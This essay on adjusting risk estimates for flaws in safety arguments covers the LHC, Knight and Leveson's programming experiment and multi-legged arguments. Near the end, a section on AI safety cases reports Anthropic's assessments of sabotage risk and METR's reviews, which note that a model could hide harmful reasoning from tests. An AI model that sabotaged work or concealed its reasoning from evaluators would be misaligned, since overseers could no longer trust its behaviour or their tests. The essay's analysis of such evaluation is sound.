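The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists who assessed this danger offered several separate arguments against it and published no probability. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. That figure might be reasonable if all the physics in the argument is right, but the chance of a flaw in the physics must be vastly larger.

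Ord and colleagues do not estimate the risk from the LHC directly. They work backwards from the largest risk that would be acceptable. The world had about 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society would accept at most L expected deaths, the risk has to satisfy

6.5 billion × P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ L.

If L is 1,000, the product of the two probabilities must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument for it. They stress that the numbers are only illustrations.

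A limit of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent guesses that most people would not have accepted RHIC if it had been certain to kill more than about ten. With a limit of ten deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the LHC argument would have to be below about one in 65,000. Society already weighs small risks against the number of people they could kill, and it is hard to see why a risk should count for less because it could kill everyone at once. However, Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova argument, reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population.

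The calculation shows how low the two probabilities had to be, but not whether they were, so it does not show that the LHC was dangerous. The LHC has since operated safely, but almost everyone in the dispute would have predicted that, so it does not settle whether the probabilities were low enough.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, argues less formally for a similar conclusion. Suppose an election model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and we have no other information. Our own confidence that the candidate will win should be much lower than this confidence inside the model, because more than one time in a billion, a programmer makes an error that ruins the results or someone swaps the candidates' names when publishing them.

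Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* reported that its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98% to 99% chance of winning. It added that a more cautious assumption would give about 95%, and that chances above 90% are difficult to estimate. Another forecaster, FiveThirtyEight, gave her 60% to 70%. Clinton lost. One election cannot prove a probability wrong, but her defeat was about 20 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's figures as on the model's.

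The gap can be much larger when a model treats an uncertain quantity as known. A reader of Scott Alexander's post quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman on a paper that put the chance of a tied presidential election at about 10⁻⁹⁰. The calculation assumed that the candidates' underlying support was known exactly. If instead one candidate's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 47% to 57% of 130 million votes, there are about 13 million possible vote totals, and the chance of a tie is about one in 13 million.

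Scott Alexander's main practical rule is that an argument we trust 99% can lower our estimate of a risk by a factor of 100 at most. This follows from Ord and colleagues' formula if we return to our starting estimate, q, when the argument is void. The second term of the formula is then q × P(not A), and our estimate can't fall below that, however small a number the argument produces. The engineer's argument has a 1.9% chance of failing, so it can lower the estimate by a factor of about 53 at most.

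Komponisto argues that scientists can avoid repeating past mistakes. Scott Alexander objects in the comments that Lord Kelvin may also have known about earlier scientists' mistakes and planned to avoid them. He suggests checking whether the best physicists of 1950 made more successful predictions for the next 50 years than those of 1850 did, which would be better evidence than either side's general impression.

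### Estimating the risk if the argument fails

The most serious objection to the formula is that nobody knows P(X | not A). When the stated risk is tiny, the formula's result is proportional to this number, so a critic can say that Ord and colleagues have replaced a careful calculation with a guess.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a strong version of this objection in a different debate, about the far future. In Reflective Altruism's *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), he complains that people often assign a chance such as 1% to a dramatic claim without arguing for it, when most such claims deserve far less. He imagines a future in which someone ties everybody up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such stories are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true.

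Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, answers that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default and demand that the other provide all the arguments. That seems right, but it also means that a skeptic of the collider risk need not accept a figure such as one in a thousand merely because it sounds modest.

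Thorstad's reasoning works best for a single detailed scenario. P(X | not A) covers every way a flaw could lead to disaster, including ways nobody has described, so it is probably larger than the probability of any one of them. How much larger depends on what we know about the system apart from the argument.

For ordinary equipment, we often know the failure rate of similar items. If vessels of roughly the same type fail at a rate of one in 1,000 per year, that rate is a sensible first estimate for a vessel whose safety calculation turns out to be worthless. The estimate may need to be higher if the vessel has an unusual design or use.

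There is no similar record for colliders, so the best approach may be to list what else would have to be true for a disaster to happen. Kent lists five conditions for strangelets: they must be stable, some must have a negative charge, RHIC must be able to make them, they must survive after the collision, and they must keep absorbing nuclei. He considers the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but thinks the last two would be plausible if the first three held.

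Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the first three conditions has a 1% chance, independently of the others, and the last two are certain. If the supernova argument fails, the chance of disaster is then one in a million. With a 0.3% chance that it fails, the added risk is three in a billion. But physicists' doubts about all three conditions may rest on the same theory of how quarks behave. If the first condition has a 1% chance and each of the other two has a 50% chance if the previous one is true, the chance of disaster rises to 0.25%, and the added risk to about one in 130,000. The second estimate of added risk is 2,500 times the first, and the assumptions that separate them would be very hard to test.

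When estimates vary this much, working backwards, as Ord and colleagues do, is more informative than picking one value. People can then argue about whether the chance of disaster is above or below a particular threshold.

### When a flaw leaves the conclusion true

A system can be safe even if its safety argument is flawed, just as a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong. The formula allows for this because P(X | not A) can be far below 1. Suppose nine out of ten flawed arguments still reach roughly the right answer, and in the tenth case the chance of disaster is 1%. P(X | not A) is then about 0.1% instead of 1%. This makes the correction ten times smaller, which is not much when allowing for a flaw has raised the risk estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more.

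An analyst may mistakenly adjust for harmless errors twice, first by leaving them out of the estimate of P(not A) and then by lowering P(X | not A) because many errors are harmless. P(X | not A) should allow only for systems that are safe despite an error that damages the argument.

### Whether doubt could lower the risk

Doubt about an argument that a risk is very small should usually raise the estimate, even if an error is as likely to have made the risk look too large as too small. This is because the true risk can be above the estimate by much more than it can be below it. If the estimate is one in a billion and the true value is equally likely to be 1,000 times higher or 1,000 times lower, the average of the two is about one in two million, or 500 times the original figure.

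When an argument implies that disaster is almost certain, the chance that the argument is flawed lowers the risk estimate rather than raises it. Gwern gives the example of an asteroid that is predicted to kill everyone. It makes no difference if the asteroid is actually powerful enough to kill humanity twice over, but it matters a great deal if it would kill only half of humanity.

Doubt about an argument does not always change the estimate. Scott Alexander gives the example of a lottery with a billion players, one named Bob. The draw could be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning is one in a billion whether or not the usual assumptions hold. In the formula, P(X | A) and P(X | not A) are equal. Alexander adds that they could differ if the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the prize a billion ways.

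A commenter on his post offers a cleverer objection about the LHC. The theories that predict microscopic black holes also predict that they will evaporate almost at once. If those theories are wrong, the collider may not be able to make black holes at all, so doubt about the physics should make us less worried. This is a good reason to give P(X | not A) a low value, but only if the two predictions fail together. The danger is that the theories are right about how black holes form and wrong about how they disappear. The commenter argues that this is very unlikely, but that argument could also be flawed.

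### Dropping a pencil

No argument can show with certainty that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If even a tiny chance of losing everything is unacceptable, the formula might seem to forbid any action, even dropping a pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about artificial intelligence with those before the Challenger accident, notes that writers on extreme risks call this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging". It considers the objection irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim there are far from tiny.

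Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world. *Not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe a specific way in which running it might cause a disaster, but have no similar account of how leaving it off might cause one.

The reply is convincing for pencils, but many real choices are less clear. A new experiment might lead to a discovery that saves the world from a different threat, and Kent accepts that a small chance of this could partly offset a small chance of catastrophe. Keeping a plant closed because its pressure vessel might fail could also harm people who depend on what it makes. The formula gives the risk of one option, so a decision also requires similar estimates for the alternatives.

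Kent also responds to the fear that strict limits would halt all progress. He points out that people could often reduce a risk, or their uncertainty about it, by doing more research first or by starting with a cautious version of an experiment. He thinks it is premature to worry until someone identifies specific activities that a strict policy would wrongly prevent.

### Applying the argument to itself

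Ord and colleagues' paper is an argument too, and it could be wrong. They accept this and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that readers should simply take a report's figure at face value. In their first example, the estimate would then be

0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million,

or about one in ten million. This is still 100 times the figure in the report. Serious doubt about the method reduces the correction by a factor of ten but does not remove it.

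They are less convincing when they say that only a flaw in decision theory could make their method go wrong. The formula is as secure as any result in probability, but the numbers people put into it are not. Someone who sets P(X | not A) too high could block a useful and harmless project without making any error in decision theory.

### A risk estimate for the pressure vessel

After three checks, with a fifth of errors invisible to all the checkers, the engineer's calculation had a 19% chance of containing at least one remaining error. Assume that one such error in ten is material, which is more favourable to the engineer than the one in four used earlier. The chance that the argument fails is then about 1.9%. Assume also that the vessel has a 1% chance of failing in a year if the argument is void. The estimate is

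0.0000001 × 0.981 + 0.01 × 0.019 = 0.00019,

or about 2 in 10,000. This is 1,900 times the engineer's figure of one in ten million. All of these inputs are invented, so the table shows what happens when one of them changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value in the example | Changed to | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 1 in 5,300 |
| Stated risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5,300 |
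| | | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance of a remaining error | 19% | 6% (independent checks) | 1 in 17,000 |
| | | 63% (no checks) | 1 in 1,600 |
| Share of errors that are material | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 52,000 |
| | | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Chance of failure if the argument is void | 1% | 10% | 1 in 530 |
| | | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| | | 1 in a million | 1 in 8.5 million |

The stated risk hardly affects the estimate. If the engineer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the estimate would still be 1 in 5,300.

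Halving any of the other three inputs roughly halves the risk, but we know much more about some than others. The chance of a remaining error changes only about tenfold between no checks and three independent ones, while the chance of failure if the argument is void could reasonably be 10% or one in 10,000. Finding out how similar vessels have performed may therefore improve the estimate more than another attempt to measure the error rate.

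The engineer's figure of one in ten million is roughly right only if the vessel would still be extremely safe with a worthless safety calculation. If the chance of failure in that case is about one in 190,000 per year, the two parts of the sum are equal. If it is much lower, the stated risk makes up most of the total.

The figure of 1% is also an average over very different errors. Suppose four in five material errors are wrong numbers that the vessel's safety margin mostly absorbs, leaving a one in 10,000 chance of failure. The fifth is a missing load that leaves a 5% chance. The average is

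0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.05,

which is almost exactly 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the missing loads. If further checks removed every wrong number, the chance that the argument fails would drop from 1.9% to about 0.4%, but the chance that the vessel fails would fall by less than 1% of its value. Catching half of the missing loads would cut it almost in half, to about 1 in 10,000.

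## Combining several safety arguments

A second safety argument reduces risk only if it would hold in cases where the first one fails. Two calculations based on the same list of loads give little protection if that list omits a load. A calculation combined with a pressure test of the finished vessel gives more protection, because the test can reveal weak steel or a wrong formula.

As with two checkers, the value of a second argument depends on how likely it is to fail when the first has failed. This chance is easy to underestimate, because an argument that is 99% reliable in general may be much less reliable in the cases where another argument has failed.

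### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The safety case for the LHC was designed to combine several arguments. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) ask whether the collider could make a tiny black hole that would consume the Earth. They give three arguments, and each one after the first assumes that the previous one has failed.

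Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off radiation and evaporate. His original derivation relied on some apparently invalid assumptions, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay, because a heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. No known law would prevent this for the tiny black holes that a particle collider might produce, which should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

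Most black holes made at the LHC would start with an electric charge, and any that didn't decay would keep it. Cosmic rays hit the Earth and the Sun with more than enough energy to make the same black holes. Electrical forces would slow the charged ones, so the Earth would trap those of up to about half the largest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would trap heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

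**If black holes lose their charge, any that could threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars.** Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, but a slow one made at the LHC might stay. The LHC can make black holes only if space has hidden dimensions that make gravity much stronger over tiny distances. If gravity returns to normal within about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If gravity returns to normal only beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, much faster than their known ages allow. Together, these limits cover every possible distance.

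| Argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Decay | The usual rules of quantum mechanics apply to black holes |
| Charge | Nothing removes the charge of a black hole that doesn't decay |
| Dense stars | Estimates of cosmic rays, of how black holes slow down and grow inside stars, and of the ages of white dwarfs are roughly right |

The first two arguments rest on the same physics, and here that makes the combination stronger. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process similar to the one that makes it decay. If physicists are wrong about decay, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, in which case the black hole would stay charged and harmless. It would be dangerous only if it lost its charge but did not decay. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they can't rule it out, because decay, unlike the loss of charge, depends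 on what happens at the edge of the black hole.

The argument from dense stars avoids this uncertainty because it depends mostly on well-tested physics at larger distances. Where the facts were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, such as the fastest possible black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies to the argument about charge, since nobody would be alive to observe that the Earth had been destroyed. However, astronomers can see many old stars like the Sun, so the argument doesn't have to rely on the Earth's survival as evidence. A more serious weakness is that the arguments about charge and dense stars both depend on how often cosmic rays would make black holes, so a large error in that rate could weaken both.

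Ord and colleagues praise the structure of this case but argue that it should not have settled the question of the LHC's safety. Both judgements seem fair. The three arguments together are much stronger than any one of them, but the same two people wrote all three, and one of them, Mangano, worked at CERN, which runs the collider.

### Programs that failed together

Arguments can fail together because they use the same data, because their writers hope for the same conclusion, or because part of the problem is difficult for everyone. The best evidence on shared difficulty comes from software. Some engineers have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and accept the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once.

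In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs.

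The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed at once. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one possible order of the points when checking whether three points lie on a line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the programmer with the most relevant experience made several of these shared faults.

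*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting among three programs still cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18 compared with a single program. A majority of the three failed on about 0.004% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate by a factor of about 600.

Their reply also describes how programs often failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. This happened because certain inputs were hard to handle. Two safety arguments could likewise contain different errors and still both fail for the same unusual vessel.

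### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they called the experiment a small class project with a "casual programming process" and too little testing. They also said that their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles had produced different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before the final tests.

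Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the newer study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. A separate NASA study of 20 programs tested this and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It used a method close to the critics' own and included one of the critics.

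Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. A stricter process might reduce shared failures, but the critics had not shown that it did. The result is narrower than people sometimes assume, because it concerns small programs for one problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They never claimed that writing several versions is useless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing could justify assuming that failures are independent in software as reliable as life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

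### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using AI systems from several companies to write programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the AI system or the language did not remove the shared failures.

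Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than necessary.

In the study by Ron and colleagues, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly by outvoting one very poor program. That program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been 173. Their conclusion that voting is useful therefore overstates the benefit of diversity. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex were free of failures, so no vote could have done better than any one of them.

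### Arguments with two legs

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models how much a second argument, or "leg", should increase confidence in a claim. The example claim is that a piece of safety software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

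The testing leg is worthless if the testers' standard for a correct output is wrong, and the proof leg is worthless if the specification is wrong. These errors may well occur together, because both the standard and the specification come from somebody's understanding of what the software should do.

In one example, the standard and the specification are each 80% likely to be right. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The table shows the remaining doubt, meaning the chance that the claim is false.

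| Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Proof only | 12% |
| 4,602 tests only | 7.4% |
| Both | 6.2% |

Multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.9%, which is about seven times too low.

Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and both together leave 4.5%. They write that the two kinds of error tend to occur together here, but the probabilities they list imply the opposite. The testers' standard is wrong 29% of the time when the specification is wrong and 62% when it is right. If we reverse this to match the text, the doubt with both legs is about 9%. The large benefit in their example therefore comes from errors that tend not to occur together.

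### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can make a claim less believable. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert is 99.6% confident in a claim about a piece of software. After the software passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 67%.

This happens because the expert expected even an acceptable program to fail about seven times in that many tests. A perfect record therefore suggests that the testers' standard is missing failures, and if the standard is wrong, the specification probably is too. Similarly, a gauge that shows a steel vessel not stretching at all under high pressure is probably disconnected.

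Adding a second leg to a safety argument can also lower confidence. In one example, 10,006 successful tests raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests increases doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. This happens because the expert thinks few programs are perfect, so a proof that a program meets a correct specification should rarely succeed. The model also assumes that the proof will always succeed if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore a sign that the specification is wrong.

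Littlewood and Wright do not know whether real experts hold beliefs like these. The examples need some unusual starting values, such as near certainty that the specification is correct, and they depend partly on the pessimistic assumption that a faulty check passes everything. They are still a good reason to write down, before a test, what results a sound system and a broken test would each give, because passing the test means little if the two are the same.

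### A second argument for the pressure vessel

The engineer's calculation has a 1.9% chance of failing, which we can round to 2%. If it fails, the vessel has a 1% chance of failing in a year, so the risk is about 200 in a million. Suppose a second argument also supports the figure of one in ten million and also has a 2% chance of a material flaw. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and the risk is

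0.0004 × 0.01 + 0.0000001,

or about 4 in a million.

To allow for dependence, we can borrow the equation that Yang and Park use for successive human tasks:

| Dependence | Chance that the second argument fails if the first has | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4 in a million |
| 5% | 6.9% | 14 in a million |
| 50% | 51% | 100 in a million |
| Complete | 100% | 200 in a million |

The equation was made for people operating a plant, and nobody has shown that it fits safety arguments. Knight and Leveson's experiment offers a rough comparison. When one of their programs failed, each of the others failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time on average, which corresponds to a dependence of slightly under 2%. That average is low partly because one program failed thousands of times when no other program did. Two arguments about the same vessel, written by engineers who share handbooks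 and data, could easily be more dependent than these programs were.

If the arguments are highly dependent, improving the second one hardly helps. At 50% dependence, halving its chance of a flaw from 2% to 1% lowers the risk by only about 1%. Reducing the dependence from 50% to 5% lowers the risk by a factor of seven.

The second argument doesn't have to support such a small number. If it shows only that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and the two arguments are independent, the total is still about 6 in a million. A simple argument for a modest limit can therefore be more useful than another elaborate calculation, especially if its simplicity makes a flaw less likely.

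### Safety cases for AI systems

AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their models, usually without a numerical probability. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might act against people's interests on their own initiative. It described the risk of such actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Readers could reasonably take this to mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so they can't compare it with the chance that the argument is flawed.

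METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low (METR, 2025). However, it thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of harmful reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. This possibility only slightly reduced METR's confidence, because METR also relied on experience with earlier models and on the limited abilities of Opus 4. In effect, this gave METR a second argument that would hold if the tests had missed something, though that argument becomes weaker as models become more capable.

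Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning or analysis in multiple places.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the use of a survey, because METR's own research had shown that people's answers to similar surveys are poorly calibrated. It adds that the argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The first problem is overconfidence, and the second is an omission, a kind of error that people rarely find when they check spreadsheets and calculations.

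These reviews are useful evidence that outside readers find flaws a developer missed, but they come from one organisation and concern one developer. They also start from the developer's own argument, which may influence what the reviewers look for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to a separate argument because METR made its own assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though that assessment still depended on the companies' participation.

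Outside review is not yet routine. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

### Choosing what to do next

An engineer with time for one more precaution could recheck the calculation, find a different argument, test a prediction, strengthen the vessel or ask a team to look for flaws in the safety case. The table starts from a risk of 200 in a million. The effects are invented, except in the first row, which uses the earlier example where checkers can't detect a fifth of errors.

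| Precaution | Assumed effect | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two more checks of the same kind | The chance of a remaining error falls from 19% to 18% | 190 in a million |
| A team that attacks the case | It finds half of the material flaws | 100 in a million |
| A test of a prediction | It reveals half of the material flaws | 100 in a million |
| A second argument | 5% dependence | 14 in a million |
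| A larger safety margin | The chance of failure if the argument is void falls from 1% to 0.1% | 20 in a million |

Rechecking is worthwhile when few people have looked at the work, but after three similar checks, a fourth is probably a poor use of the engineer's time.

A team that attacks the case has a reason to look for omissions. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that there is danger, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. They think that methods like this, together with replication and tests, could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems too optimistic, because they give no data for it and measured detection rates suggest that a single review is more likely to remove half of the flaws than 99% of them. The engineer could plant a few realistic flaws in a similar case to see how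 many the team notices.

Testing a calculation is especially valuable when it also predicts something common enough to observe. If it predicts how far the vessel's wall will stretch at a given pressure, or how often small leaks will occur in similar vessels, the engineer can compare those figures with measurements. A wrong prediction would be a clear warning, but a correct one gives less reassurance about conditions outside the test, such as years of repeated heating and cooling.

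A larger safety margin works even if nobody finds the flaw in the argument, which makes it attractive when the argument is hard to check. It has to protect against the right danger, though. Thicker steel helps if the engineer has underestimated the pressure, but it may do little if the steel is brittle, and a thicker wall can develop more stress when its temperature changes quickly.

Before commissioning a second argument, the engineer should list the assumptions of both side by side. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for causes that could disable all of their backup systems and change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. If both arguments use the same list of loads, having someone else draw up a new list from the original requirements may reduce the risk more than improving either calculation.
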